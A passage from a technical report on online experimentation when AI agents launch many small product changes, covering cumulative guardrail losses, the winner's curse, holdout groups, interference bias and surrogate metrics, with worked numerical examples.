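Smaller losses per launch do more total damage before anyone notices them. Halving the loss per launch quadruples the number of launches needed to detect it, so the total damage before detection doubles. At the running example's pace of 20 launches a week, the company would detect a 0.02% loss in two weeks with the larger tests and in about 15 weeks with the smaller ones. If agents replace a few large changes with many tiny ones, as AgentX's results suggest they might, the company will find its losses later even with the same number of users in each test.

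Wang and colleagues report effects that can be added up across launches, although for a metric the company wants to raise. Their agents made seven improvements on YouTube's main surface. If the estimates are independent, the effects on the YouTube-wide metric add up to a gain of 0.20%, with an interval from 0.10% to 0.30%. So these launches show no sign of a net loss, even though two of the seven estimates were negative. But they are published successes, so the total looks better than it would for everything the agents launched.

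Losses can be added up across launches only if every experiment measures the same metric. AgentX's guardrails vary by line of business, so nobody could add up the effects of its e-commerce experiments on video watch time, for example, unless the platform also recorded watch time in those experiments. A company can store the estimate for a metric even in experiments where that metric isn't a guardrail and can't block a launch.

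The simple formula for the standard error also assumes that the estimates are independent. When agents test several candidates at once against a single control group, random error in that group affects all the estimates. If every five launches shared a control group, the standard error of the total over 200 launches would be 1.2% instead of 0.71%. A 4% loss would still be detectable, but the calculation has to account for the shared control groups.

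Small errors in the experimentation system add up too. A logging fault that makes every treatment group look 0.005% better would hide a percentage point of loss over 200 launches. No single A/A test could find a fault that small, but a company can add up the results of its A/A tests in the same way, and without such a fault the total should be close to zero.

### Why the total can look better than it is

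The biggest problem with adding up estimates is that companies often use the same data to choose which changes to launch. Suppose every change truly lowers the guardrail by 0.02%, the standard error is 0.05%, and the company uses a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.125%. A change passes if its estimate is above about −0.04%. Many changes pass because chance made them look better than they are, and the average estimate among all passing changes is +0.007%. Adding up the estimates for 200 of them gives an apparent gain of 1.4%, but the metric has really fallen by about 4%.

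Alcain and colleagues call this the "Safe" winner's curse. They warn that if teams keep revising a change until it passes the guardrail, they will launch variants that passed by luck, and the guardrail metric will erode over time. The ordinary winner's curse is the same effect on the target metric, where the estimated gains from winning changes tend to be too high.

A company can get the total wrong even if it never screens on the guardrail. If chance puts more heavy users in the treatment group, the estimates for the target and the guardrail may both rise. Choosing changes with high target estimates then favours those whose guardrail estimates are too high by chance. In the selection model, suppose the noise in the two estimates has a correlation of +0.3 and the guardrail's standard error is 0.05%. The noise then adds 0.02% to the average guardrail estimate of the chosen changes, which cancels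 their average loss. The estimates would add up to about zero while the metric fell by nearly 4%.

Adding more launches does not help, because each has the same bias, and the company just becomes more confident in the wrong number. Chou and colleagues point out that the bias shrinks only when each experiment has more users.

The most direct solution is to run the comparison again after the decision, with a new random assignment, and count only the second estimate. Because that estimate played no part in the decision, chance is as likely to lower it as to raise it. Repeating every comparison takes a lot of resources, but a company can repeat a random sample. If it reran 50 of the 200 launches at full size and scaled up the result, the total would have a standard error of about 1.9%, which would give it roughly a 70% chance of detecting a 4% loss.

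A company can instead split the users in each experiment randomly into two halves, using one to make the launch decision and the other to measure the guardrail. Each half gives a standard error of 0.071% rather than 0.05%, so the total over 200 launches has a standard error of 1%, which is still small compared with a 4% loss. The test behind each decision is weaker because it uses only half the users. The split works only if the agent can't see data from the measurement half before it decides.

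Chou and colleagues use a more efficient version to judge launch rules. They divide each past experiment into several parts, apply the rule to all but one, and measure the outcome in the part left out, repeating this until each part has been left out once. In 123 Netflix tests, the raw estimates exaggerated the gains and made one launch rule look far better than another. With the split data, the two rules looked about equal. A company could use this method to measure its launch rule's average effect on a guardrail.

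In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta argue that repeating experiments on a large scale costs too much and that splitting them reduces how many a platform can run. They prefer to keep all the data and correct the estimates afterwards with shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards a central value and pulls noisy estimates harder. Very large effects keep almost their full size, so severe harms remain visible.

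The value that estimates are shrunk towards matters a great deal when looking for accumulating harm. Mudd and colleagues set it to zero, which is cautious for claimed gains but not for losses. If true guardrail effects vary as much as the noise does, ordinary shrinkage towards zero halves every estimate, so a true total loss of 4% would appear as 2%. Shrinking towards the average effect of similar changes avoids this, provided that selecting changes with lucky results has not distorted that average.

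The agent-run system described in *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) is a real example of how much a correction can matter. Its agents rewrite the instructions of Ash, a mental health chatbot. In each cycle, the agents study recent conversations and write new versions. Clinicians review these, and the company then tests up to three for about 48 hours. It keeps the one that brings the most users back the next day, provided it beats the current version.

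Seven of eight cycles produced a winner, but only two of those gains were significant on their own. The raw gains compounded to 29.4%. The researchers then pulled each gain towards the average of all 19 versions tested, including the losers, and the total fell to 13.2%, with an interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. By this estimate, luck accounted for more than half of the raw total. The whole interval is above zero, so the eight noisy tests together established a gain, even though most were inconclusive alone. Losses on a guardrail would add up in the same way.

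### Watching the metric itself

Spotify's longitudinal guardrails also track the metric's actual level over months. If the crash rate has risen by 0.3 percentage points in half a year, someone should find out why. Spotify suggests alerting the relevant teams when a metric's rolling average crosses a set boundary. This method doesn't assume that experiment estimates are independent or free of selection bias, and it also captures the effects of changes that nobody tested.

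A trend is hard to attribute because many things can cause it. Crashes may rise because of a new phone model, and usage may fall because of the summer holidays. A growing audience can also hide a decline in how well the product serves each person. For Ash, next-day retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the eight cycles, close to the corrected estimate of 13.2%. Zhu and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because the app was changing in other ways at the same time.

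Trends are more useful for harms that should stay near a fixed level. Ash's agents could not keep a version that did worse than the current one on automated checks for safety violations or sycophancy. In the fourth cycle, these checks ruled out a version that gave sycophantic replies in 13.78% of messages, compared with 2.72% for the version then in use. Comparing each new version with the current one would not stop a slow rise over many cycles, because the current version would already include the earlier increases. The levels across cycles would show such a rise. Sycophancy in the versions that Zhu and colleagues kept stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7%, and safety violations never exceeded 0.04% of messages.

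The sum of the launches' estimated effects and the metric's trend are most informative together. If both show a 4% loss, the launches are the likely cause. If the metric has fallen by 4% but the estimated effects add up to zero, the cause may lie outside the experiments, the estimates may be biased, or the effects may have grown after the tests ended. A company can distinguish between these explanations by measuring the launches' total effect directly, comparing users who received them with users who never did.

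## Keeping a holdout group to measure the combined effect

A holdout group keeps the version of the product from a fixed date, whereas an ordinary control group uses a version that already includes earlier launches and the losses they caused. After 200 launches, the difference between the holdout group and everyone else is the combined effect of all 200, including those whose own tests detected no effect.

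### Running a holdout

1. Decide which metrics to compare, on what date, and what the company will do if one of them has fallen. *SQR* (2018), a paper on releasing features in stages, reports that most long-term holdouts for single features run for a long time and then end without anyone learning anything.
2. Before the first launch, draw the group at random from user accounts. Companies usually choose 1–5% of users. New accounts should enter the group at the same rate.
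3. Make the experimentation platform check for membership before it shows anyone a new feature. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* warns that a single team that forgets to exclude the group contaminates it. Hundreds of teams launch changes at Spotify, so its platform enforces the rule. An agent should have no way to edit the membership list.
4. Let launches build up for a fixed period, then stop adding them for two to four weeks while recent effects settle. This schedule comes from GrowthBook, a maker of experimentation software.
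5. Compare the groups over those last weeks only. In the running example, an average over all ten weeks of launches would show a loss of about 2%, half the loss at the end.
6. Release the group by giving its members the current product, record the result, and draw a new group.

The company also has to choose whom to compare the holdout with. *Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments*, by Goetz-Weiss and Cai, describes a second small group that takes part in no tests and receives only the changes that launch. GrowthBook instead uses a sample of ordinary users, who have also been in tests of changes that failed. Agents make this choice more important. Of the 100 changes that AgentX tested live, 90 did not qualify for launch. Some of those may have made the product worse during testing, and only the comparison with ordinary users includes that harm.

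According to GrowthBook, product teams at Facebook and X kept 5% or less of their traffic off all new features for six months, then released the group and started again. Teams at X spent the following quarter measuring the result, which helps capture effects that build slowly. Suppose a company spreads its launches evenly over six months, and each effect takes a month to reach half its final size, as Sigerson and colleagues report for changes to social media ranking. A comparison on the last day of the six months would show 76% of the eventual combined effect, and an average over the next quarter would show about 90%.

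### How small a loss a holdout can detect

Let *h* be the number of users in the holdout, *r* the number in the comparison group and *c* the metric's coefficient of variation. The standard error of the relative difference is *c*√(1/*h* + 1/*r*), and the smallest effect that the comparison can reliably detect is again 2.8 standard errors. In the running example *c* is 1, and a 1% holdout has one million users against 99 million others:

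2.8 × √(1/1,000,000 + 1/99,000,000) = 0.28%

Almost all the noise comes from the smaller group. The next table gives the same calculation for other sizes.

| Share held out | Product with 100 million users | Product with one million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.28% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

If the metric's standard deviation were three times its mean, every figure would triple. Comparing the 1% holdout with a second group of the same size, as in Goetz-Weiss and Cai's design, would raise the 0.28% figure to 0.40%.

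In the larger product, the 3.9% loss is about 39 standard errors from zero. The holdout could reliably detect the decline after about 14 launches, which takes less than a week at the running example's pace. A holdout makes one comparison with one standard error, however many launches it covers. Adding up the estimates from separate tests would take 49 launches to detect the decline as reliably, even with 8 million users in each group, because each test adds its own noise. The earlier figure of 39 launches was for a one-sided test.

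A holdout on the smaller product would probably detect a 3.9% loss too, with 97% power, but it would have only a 17% chance of detecting a 1% loss. In *Holdouts*, Martini (2023) advises companies smaller than Facebook to skip holdouts if they can spare only 1% of users.

A single holdout measures the combined effect of all 200 launches, so it cannot show which launch caused a loss. In the running example, no single launch is responsible, since each lowers the metric by 0.02%. A company can still narrow down the source of a loss by running several holdouts at once, with each group missing one team's launches and receiving everyone else's. If five teams made 40 launches each, each team's launches would lower the metric by 0.8%, which a 1% holdout for each team would detect. The five groups would include 5% of users in total. Similarly, a holdout that misses only the agents' launches would measure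 the effect of those launches separately from the effect of people's launches.

### When the sum and the holdout disagree

Companies have mostly used holdouts to check gains they had already claimed. These claims tend to be too high because of the winner's curse. In an example from Goetz-Weiss and Cai, a change has a true effect of 5% but launches only if its estimated effect is at least 6%, so it launches only when its effect is overestimated.

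*Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) addresses this bias in the total effect of launched features. Airbnb, where Shen worked, checked such totals against a holdout group. GrowthBook reports that the simple sum of the gains was twice the holdout's result, and that a sum corrected for the bias was still 1.3 times that result. GrowthBook gives no confidence intervals, so chance may account for part of either difference.

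Some of the remaining excess probably comes from effects that fade. Sigerson and colleagues report that a badging feature at Pinterest raised daily users by 7% soon after its experiment began, but that the gain later shrank to 2.5%. A sum that used the early figure would still count the full 7%.

*Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), from Amazon, warns that inflated totals distort how companies divide resources between product groups. An agent with an inflated record could likewise be given extra traffic. Inflated totals also distort trade-offs, since a company that accepted a 4% fall in a guardrail metric for a reported 10% gain on its target may have gained only 5%. Airbnb's factors cannot correct a guardrail total, however, because selection can give that total the wrong sign.

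Martini considers a holdout result equal to 80% of the summed gains worth celebrating, but sees 20% as a sign that something is wrong with how the company runs experiments, such as tests that may be too small or too short. He adds that holdouts occasionally show that a whole series of apparently successful experiments achieved nothing or harmed key metrics, though he gives no examples.

Datadog, which employs Goetz-Weiss and Cai, sells a statistical correction as an alternative to a holdout for companies that cannot spare the users or the time. It shrinks each estimate towards the overall pattern of past effects. The method assumes that this pattern stays the same and that launches don't interfere with one another. A company that has just handed its experiments to agents has probably changed the pattern, so it has more reason than before to keep a holdout.

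### How holdouts go wrong

**Resets.** Each new holdout starts from the current product, which includes all earlier losses. In the running example, five ten-week holdouts in a row would each show a loss of 3.9%, and a manager who saw only the latest one would not know that the metric had fallen by 18%. Compounding the recorded results gives the correct total for immediate effects but understates slow ones. Suppose changes launch steadily through the month, each takes a month to reach half its final effect, and the company resets the group every month. A comparison at the end of the month would show only 28% of the final effect. The rest develops after the reset in both new groups, so the next comparison doesn't detect it. The company can avoid this by keeping a second, smaller group for much longer, as Facebook did for two years with its quality-ranking terms.

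If the launches drive away 4% of users and the company averages minutes of use only over users who are still active, the average may not fall. It may even rise if the least keen users leave first. The comparison therefore has to include everyone originally assigned to each group, counting zero minutes for those who have left.

Visitors without an account are hard to keep in a holdout because their cookies expire and they switch devices. Someone in the holdout can return as an apparently new visitor and receive the launched changes. If this happened to a fifth of the holdout, a true loss of 3.9% would look like 3.1%. Microsoft advises using unstable identifiers such as cookies only for short experiments.

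A company cannot keep a security fix or a new shared database from 1% of its users, so any harm from such a change affects both groups and comparing them won't reveal it. Protections against serious harm should also go to everyone, for the reasons that made TikTok's year-long experiment so troubling, even though the holdout then cannot measure their effects.

Engineers have to give every launch a switch that turns it off for the holdout, and they have to keep the old version working until the holdout ends. Martini adds that a holdout requires separate documentation and support staff who know the old features. At 20 launches a week, a six-month holdout would accumulate about 520 switches, and new code would have to work both with all of the earlier changes and with none of them. If engineers neglect the old version, its faults make the launches look better than they are.

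Recommendation models constantly retrain on user behavior. Martini warns against freezing the holdout's model on the starting date, because its training data would go stale. If staleness alone lowered the holdout's metric by 2%, a true 3.9% loss from the launches would look like a 1.9% loss.

Retraining the old model on everyone's data keeps it up to date, but the launches have shaped most of the behaviour in that data, so they indirectly affect the holdout too. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (Johari, Page and Weintraub, 2023) cites research showing that shared training data can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Training the old model only on a 1% holdout gives it about a hundredth of the current model's data. A fairer design uses two small groups of equal size, each with a model trained only on its own users. Both models will perform worse than the one in general use,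 so the comparison still may not match the effect of a full launch. Agents like YouTube's rewrite ranking models, which is the hardest kind of change to hold out.

### Agents and holdouts compete for the same settings

Holdouts already block some of the agents' ideas at Kuaishou. Conflicts over settings accounted for 64.7% of the ideas rejected in *AgentX*, and some of those settings were reserved for holdouts. *AgentX* does not report how many, and the share may be small.

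The engineers propose leaving holdouts unchanged and having software check which settings are free before the agents start generating ideas. A manager could instead take the same figure as a reason to end holdouts early or to exempt the settings that agents request most often. But many small changes accumulate in those settings, so exempting them would exclude the launches whose combined effect most needs measuring.

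A smaller holdout can miss larger losses, especially when the product has few users. For a product with 100 million users, cutting the holdout from 1% to 0.1% raises the smallest detectable loss from 0.28% to 0.89%, which is still low enough to catch the running example's loss easily. For a product with one million users, a 0.1% holdout contains only 1,000 people and could reliably detect only losses of about 9% or more.

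### When the harm reaches both groups

A holdout is still a comparison between two groups of users, so interference biases it just as it biases a short test. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, use a simple model that shows why. Leaving out random noise, a person's outcome is

*Y* = α + β*Z* + γρ

*Z* is 1 for people who receive the change and 0 for everyone else. ρ is the share of a person's contacts or competitors who receive it. β is the direct effect of the change, and γ is the effect of everyone else having it.

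A full launch moves both *Z* and ρ from 0 to 1, so its effect is β + γ. In a test that assigns people individually, the two groups have on average the same share of treated contacts, so the γρ term cancels and the test measures only β.

Suppose a series of launches on a social network lowers satisfaction by 1% directly, and by another 3% because of what people's friends now post. The total loss is 4%, but a holdout shows 1%, because nearly all the friends of holdout members have received the launches, so the members have also suffered most of the other 3%. A larger holdout would only measure the 1% more precisely.

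When people or sellers compete with each other, β and γ often have opposite signs, and the test exaggerates the effect. Airbnb measured this in March 2019 with an experiment on 2.6 million listings that gave some listings higher guest fees and others lower ones. The company grouped the listings into clusters of up to 1,000, based on which ones people viewed in the same search session. In a quarter of the clusters, it assigned fees listing by listing. In the rest, it gave every listing in a cluster the same treatment.

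Higher fees reduced bookings by an estimated 0.345 per listing in the listing-by-listing test and by 0.277, about 20% less, in the clustered test. When fees varied between similar listings, guests could switch to a cheaper one, which added bookings to the control group. After a launch, all listings would have the higher fees, so guests couldn't switch this way. Holtz and colleagues treat 20% as the minimum share of the first estimate due to switching, because guests also compare listings from different clusters.

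In this case the ordinary test overstated a loss, so a guardrail on bookings would have been too strict. The same bias would overstate the benefit of a fee cut.

### Price tests that point the wrong way

When the outcome is revenue or profit, competition between the groups can reverse the sign of the measured effect. In an example with invented numbers, a company tests a 1% price cut on half of its listings.

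| | Price | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listings with the cut, during the test | −1% | +1.25% | +0.25% |
| Other listings, during the test | 0 | −0.75% | −0.75% |
| All listings, after launch | −1% | +0.5% | −0.5% |

The test shows 1% more revenue from the listings with the price cut, mostly because they took sales from the others. Once every listing has the lower price, there are no others to take sales from, and revenue falls by 0.5%. An agent that trusts the test will launch the cut and then test another. If buyers keep responding in the same way, 20 rounds lower revenue by about 10%, even though every test showed a gain. Martini calls this pattern ratcheting. A holdout of listings would appear to confirm the agent's success, because the held-out listings would have kept their higher prices and lost sales to the cheaper ones.

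Johari and colleagues derived the conditions for such reversals and applied them to published estimates for Airbnb markets in major US cities. Every market was susceptible when the test assigned prices by listing, as pricing tests usually do. This result comes from a model, so it does not show how often Airbnb has made this mistake. The paper also gives a correction for tests that split the listings equally, which is valid if the model's assumptions hold.

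Assigning customers instead of listings keeps one shopper from seeing both prices, but customers can still compete for the same rooms. Goods that expire, such as a night's stay, also have a timing problem called lead-day bias. *The Price is Right* (Le and Deng, 2023) found at Airbnb that this bias can also give a short price test the opposite sign from the long-term effect.

Correcting for interference is sometimes a mistake. *When Does Interference Matter?* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2025) models tests that assign customers individually on a platform with limited stock. Suppose a change pushes bookings in the same direction however much stock is left. If its total effect is zero, it must have no effect at any level of stock, so the experiment is effectively an A/A test and the usual false-positive rate holds. In realistic settings, the ordinary, uncorrected test also had more power than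 an unbiased one.

That result is useful to a company that only needs to know whether bookings rise or fall. It is less useful for guardrails, because checking a loss against a margin requires knowing its size as well as its direction. The result also doesn't hold for changes that raise bookings when many rooms are free and lower them when few are, as a pricing agent's changes might. The ordinary test can then perform far worse than an unbiased one.

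### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Interference can also come from people outside the experiment. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed ranking to favour posts that prompted interactions such as comments. Publishers and political parties reportedly responded by posting angrier content.

A short test on a small share of users would be unlikely to reveal such a response, because publishers have little reason to change what they write for 1% of their audience. The harm starts after the launch, when the new ranking determines how many people see each post, and it affects everyone, including the holdout group. Holdout members still have the old ranking, but it selects from the same angrier supply of posts. Comparing the two groups would show how the rankings handle that supply, but would not measure the change in supply.

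Analysts should plot the level of satisfaction in each group over time, because the difference between the groups cannot reveal a decline in the holdout. If satisfaction falls among people who have received none of the launches, the cause may be a season, a news event or a rival product, but it may also be the launches' effect on what other people post.

### Randomising clusters, regions and time periods

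Assigning whole clusters keeps more of the interference inside each group. In the social network example, if 60% of a person's friends belong to the same cluster, a clustered holdout would measure the 1% direct loss and 60% of the 3% indirect loss. That totals 2.8%, compared with a true loss of 4%. The amount captured depends on the clusters, and randomly formed ones would capture almost none of the indirect loss.

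The cost is statistical power. People in a cluster resemble each other, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand unrelated people. With equal clusters of *m* people, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)κ

where κ is the share of the metric's variation that lies between clusters. With clusters of 1,000 and a κ of 1%, the variance is 11 times as large and the standard error 3.3 times. A 1% holdout of 100 million users could then detect a loss of 0.93% instead of 0.28%. That is still small enough to catch the running example's loss with ease, so a very large product can afford a clustered holdout. Individual experiments suffer more. A test that needed a million users in each group would need 11 million.

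Few companies could run every test this way, but they can use Airbnb's design for an occasional large change, testing it both ways to measure the ordinary method's bias. This would not work for a loss of 0.02%, because a bias of one-fifth of that loss would be only 0.004%, which is too small to measure.

Holding out whole regions captures effects that holding out clusters of friends misses. If publishers mostly write for readers in their own country, those in a country that kept the old ranking would also keep their old incentives. But the number of regions limits the precision, and adding users hardly helps. Suppose a company holds out 10 of 100 similar regions, and the standard deviation across regions of the metric's change over the period is 2%. The smallest detectable loss is about 1.9%. With a standard deviation of 5%, it would be 4.7%, and the comparison could easily miss the loss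 in the running example.

Marketplaces can also assign buyers and sellers separately and apply the change only when both the buyer and the seller are in the treatment group. Holtz and colleagues report that this reduces the bias without much loss of precision. The method does not suit changes such as a new pricing tool, which works for a seller whoever the buyer is. For ranking changes, *A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking Experiments* (Goli, Lambrecht and Yoganarasimhan, 2023) proposes correcting the estimates with data from past A/B tests, which requires no new experiment.

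A company can also run a switchback experiment, which switches the entire market between the old version and the new one, choosing the version for each period at random. Everyone has the same version at the same time, so one group cannot take sales from the other. The experiment's precision depends on the number of periods, and users have to tolerate a product that keeps changing. Effects must also fade before the next switch. On Airbnb, guests often return over days or weeks before they book, so a booking made under one version may be partly due to the other. The experiment would largely miss an effect that takes a month to reach half its full size, because the effect would be spread across both versions.

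## Predicting long-term effects from short tests

A holdout shows how launches affect people only after months of exposure. To find out sooner, a company has to predict the long-term effect of each change from a test that lasts a week or two. How much it can trust the prediction depends partly on how often early effects are the opposite of long-term ones.

### How often short tests mislead

Short tests usually show the correct direction of a long-term effect. The specialists at the 2026 workshop agreed on this, and Sigerson and colleagues cite published evidence for it. Researchers at Microsoft looked for an experiment with a significant result in one direction that later became significant in the other, but found none. Google found that the short-run effect usually has the same sign as the long-run effect. The workshop participants said reversals are more common when a change affects the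 quality or relevance of content, when a game extracts more money from its players until they leave, and when lead-day bias distorts a price test.

Four published reversals concern quality or relevance. One is Facebook's experiment with a feed that used fewer quality terms. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that the terms against clickbait and "adsfarm" content mattered most. YouTube did roughly the opposite when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group.

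Facebook also tried sending some people only a few, highly relevant notifications. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the company's data scientists, these people used Facebook less at first. The team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use it more, so it kept the experiment running for a year. Usage gradually recovered and ended up higher than with the normal number of notifications. Bing engineers deliberately made search results worse. People put more effort into rewriting their queries to finish the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

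| Change | Early result | Later result | Likely decision after a short test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes quality terms | About 0.4% more impressions after a month | Less activity after two years | Launch a harmful change |
| Bing worsens its search results | More effort spent on queries | Fewer return visits | Launch a harmful change, if judged by queries |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months | Reject a good change |
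| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Less usage | More usage after a year | Reject a good change |

A guardrail on watch time with a 0.25% margin would have blocked YouTube's change. Wrongly rejecting changes like this one and wrongly launching changes like the other two both push a product towards content that holds people's attention now but drives them away later.

The evidence that reversals are rare comes from an unusual set of experiments. Teams stop a test early when it goes badly, so few clearly harmful changes produce long-term data. Companies also save long tests for their most important changes, because these tests tie up engineers and users. A company therefore knows more about whether early gains last than about whether early losses grow. Even a low rate of reversals adds up when agents launch many changes. At a platform that launches 1,000 changes a year, a 1% rate would mean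 ten that do the opposite of what their tests showed.

Even without a reversal, the size of an effect can change a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook test of a feed that showed posts in roughly chronological order. Time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

### Building a surrogate index

A surrogate index is meant to predict the final size of an effect as well as its direction. Suppose a company wants to know how a change will affect the share of users still active after six months, but can run the test for only one week.

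1. **Fit a model to past data.** The company takes earlier users whose six-month outcome it already knows, and models that outcome from what they did in their first week. Suppose each extra visit goes with a 2-point higher chance of staying, and each complaint with a 5-point lower chance.
2. **Predict the outcome for both groups.** After a week of the new test, the company applies the model to every user in the treatment and control groups.
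3. **Subtract.** The average prediction in the treatment group minus the average in the control group is the estimated long-term effect. If the change adds 0.10 visits and 0.03 complaints per user, the estimate is 0.10 × 2 − 0.03 × 5 = +0.05 points.

The simplest index, called an autosurrogate, predicts a long-term metric only from its own early values, for example two months of viewing from the first two weeks. The workshop's participants found autosurrogates hard to improve on. They also distrusted elaborate models, because a team that cannot explain why an index moved soon stops trusting it. But some outcomes have no useful short-term version. A one-week test cannot measure monthly active users, and most people do not book a holiday in any given week.

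### What has to be true for the prediction to work

Let *W* be 1 for users who receive the change and 0 for the control group. *S* stands for the short-term measures, *X* for what the company knew about each user before the test, and *Y* for the long-term outcome. The model fitted to past data is μ(*S*, *X*), the expected value of *Y* for someone with those measures. Athey and colleagues show that its predictions give the true effect under three assumptions. Random assignment takes care of one, which is that the two groups are comparable to begin with. The other two are harder to satisfy:

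- **Surrogacy:** *Y* is independent of *W* given *S* and *X*. In words, once you know what someone did in the first week and what they were like before it, learning which group they were in tells you nothing more about their future.
- **Comparability:** the distribution of *Y* given *S* and *X* is the same in the new experiment as in the past data. A person who makes five visits this year has the same prospects as a similar person who made five visits last year.

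The argument takes three steps. All the averages below are over users in the new experiment.

E[*Y* | *W*] = E[ E[*Y* | *S*, *X*, *W*] | *W* ], because averaging the group averages gives the overall average

= E[ E[*Y* | *S*, *X*] | *W* ], by surrogacy

= E[ μ(*S*, *X*) | *W* ], by comparability

The average outcome in each group therefore equals the average prediction, and subtracting one group from the other gives the long-term effect.

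Surrogacy fails when a change affects the future by a route that the short-term measures miss. In the class-size example, smaller classes may raise later earnings by improving skills that test scores do not capture. Product launches add another problem because a launched change keeps affecting people after the test ends. One week of extra advertisements may barely change a user's behaviour, but another 25 weeks may drive the user away. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change violates the classical surrogacy assumption by definition. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* addresses this by including treatment assignment in the model alongside short-term metrics and user attributes.

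The method worked well in a job training experiment in California, where Athey and colleagues compared its predictions with nine years of real outcomes. Using six quarters of data, it came close to the programme's nine-year effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the real outcomes. The setting was more favourable than a two-week test used to predict a feature's effect over six months, because the data covered a sixth of the period rather than about a thirteenth, and because a training programme ends while a launched feature usually stays in place.

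A company cannot test the surrogacy assumption with the usual data, because the test requires data on both the treatment and the long-term outcome for the same people. The past data include the outcome but not the treatment, and the new experiment has not run long enough to measure the outcome. The company therefore has to run at least some experiments long enough to measure it.

### The surrogate paradox

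A change can reduce retention even while improving a short-term measure that predicts it. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) explain how this could happen at a streaming service in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*.

| Subscribers | Share of users | Daily viewing | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to cancel | 80% | +10 minutes | No change |
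| Close to cancelling | 20% | −5 minutes | −4 points |
| Everyone | 100% | +7 minutes | −0.8 points |

The average gain in viewing is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 minutes, and the average change in retention is 0.2 × −4 = −0.8 points. If each extra minute was associated with 0.1 points more retention in past data, the index would predict a gain of 0.7 points. Ten such launches would lower retention by about 8 points, while the index would predict a total gain of 7.

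The company could avoid the mistake if it knew before the test which subscribers were close to cancelling. For them, 5 fewer minutes of viewing goes with a loss of 4 points, or 0.8 points per minute, while viewing makes no difference for everyone else. An index with a separate slope for each group would correctly predict a change of 0.2 × −5 × 0.8 = −0.8 points. So it helps to build the index from what the company already knows about its subscribers, and to look at results for those at risk of leaving as well as the average for all subscribers.

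Averages are not the only source of trouble. People with a lot of free time watch more and also keep their subscriptions longer, so past data exaggerate how much watching causes people to stay. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives a small example in symbols. Let *U* be free time, and suppose that

*S* = *W* + *U* and *Y* = *S* + *U*

The change affects the long-term outcome *Y* only through the short-term measure *S*, but an index based on *S* still overstates the effect. In past data, before anyone received the change, *W* is 0 and *S* equals *U*, so *Y* equals 2*S*. A model fitted to those data predicts two units of *Y* for each unit of *S*. The change raises *S* by 1, so the index predicts an effect of 2. Substituting the first equation into the second gives *Y* = *W* + 2*U*, so the true effect is 1. The prediction is too high because half of the relationship in the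 past data came from free time, which the change cannot increase.

With a single short-term measure, this kind of error exaggerates losses as much as gains, which would only make a guardrail too strict. But an index with several measures can get the direction wrong, because an exaggerated benefit on one measure can hide harm on another. In the earlier example, 0.10 extra visits and 0.03 extra complaints gave a predicted gain of 0.05 points. If free time accounted for half of the link between visits and staying, each visit would be worth 1 point instead of 2. The visits would then add 0.10 points and the complaints would subtract 0.15, so the true effect would be a loss of 0.05 points.

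### Narrow intervals around a wrong answer

Estimates from a surrogate index look very precise because the predictions leave out the variation the model can't explain, so they vary less from person to person than the real outcomes do. If the short-term measures explain a share *R*² of the variation in the outcome, the standard error of the predicted effect is about √*R*² times that of the effect measured on the real outcome. With an *R*² of 4%, it is a fifth as large. A worse model therefore gives a narrower interval, and a model that predicted the same outcome for everyone would give an effect of zero with no uncertainty.

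This precision would make small losses easier to detect if the index had no bias. Suppose the guardrail in the running example is a long-term outcome that takes months to observe. Detecting a 0.02% loss directly would take 400 million users in each group. With an index that explains 4% of the variation in that outcome, it would take 16 million, which the product has. But a bias of 0.02% in the index could hide the entire loss, and the narrow confidence interval would make it easier for a harmful change to pass a non-inferiority test.

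Chen tested such intervals on a public data set from an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The long-term outcomes were already known, so Chen hid some of them and tried to estimate the long-term effect from early signals of interest. The surrogate index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A check that compares the index with an estimate that does not depend on surrogacy detected a problem in only 11% of random splits of the data.

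The same check did detect the violation in a data set of 14 million users, but even large companies can't fully rely on it. In Chen's simulations, a sample ten times as large made smaller violations detectable, but it also narrowed the intervals, so smaller violations were enough to make them unreliable. At both sample sizes, some violations were large enough to do this but too small to detect in most data sets.

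**Using the outcomes that have arrived.** The alternative that Chen recommends, called PPI++, works when some people in the experiment have already reached the long-term outcome. Users usually join a test over several weeks. If they join evenly over four weeks and the outcome takes two weeks to observe, a review after 2.8 weeks has final results for two-sevenths of the people enrolled so far. The estimate is

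*D*<sub>real</sub> + λ(*D*<sub>predicted, all</sub> − *D*<sub>predicted, finished</sub>)

Each *D* is a difference between the treatment and control groups. The first uses real outcomes from people who have finished, the second uses predictions for everyone, and the third uses predictions for those who have finished. λ determines how much weight the predictions get.

Suppose the finished users show a real loss of 0.5 points, while the model predicts a gain of 0.2 points for them and 0.3 points for everyone. With λ at 1, the estimate is −0.5 + (0.3 − 0.2) = −0.4 points. The surrogate index alone would have given +0.3 points. If the finished users are a random sample, the two predicted effects differ only by chance, so a bad model adds noise but does not bias the result.

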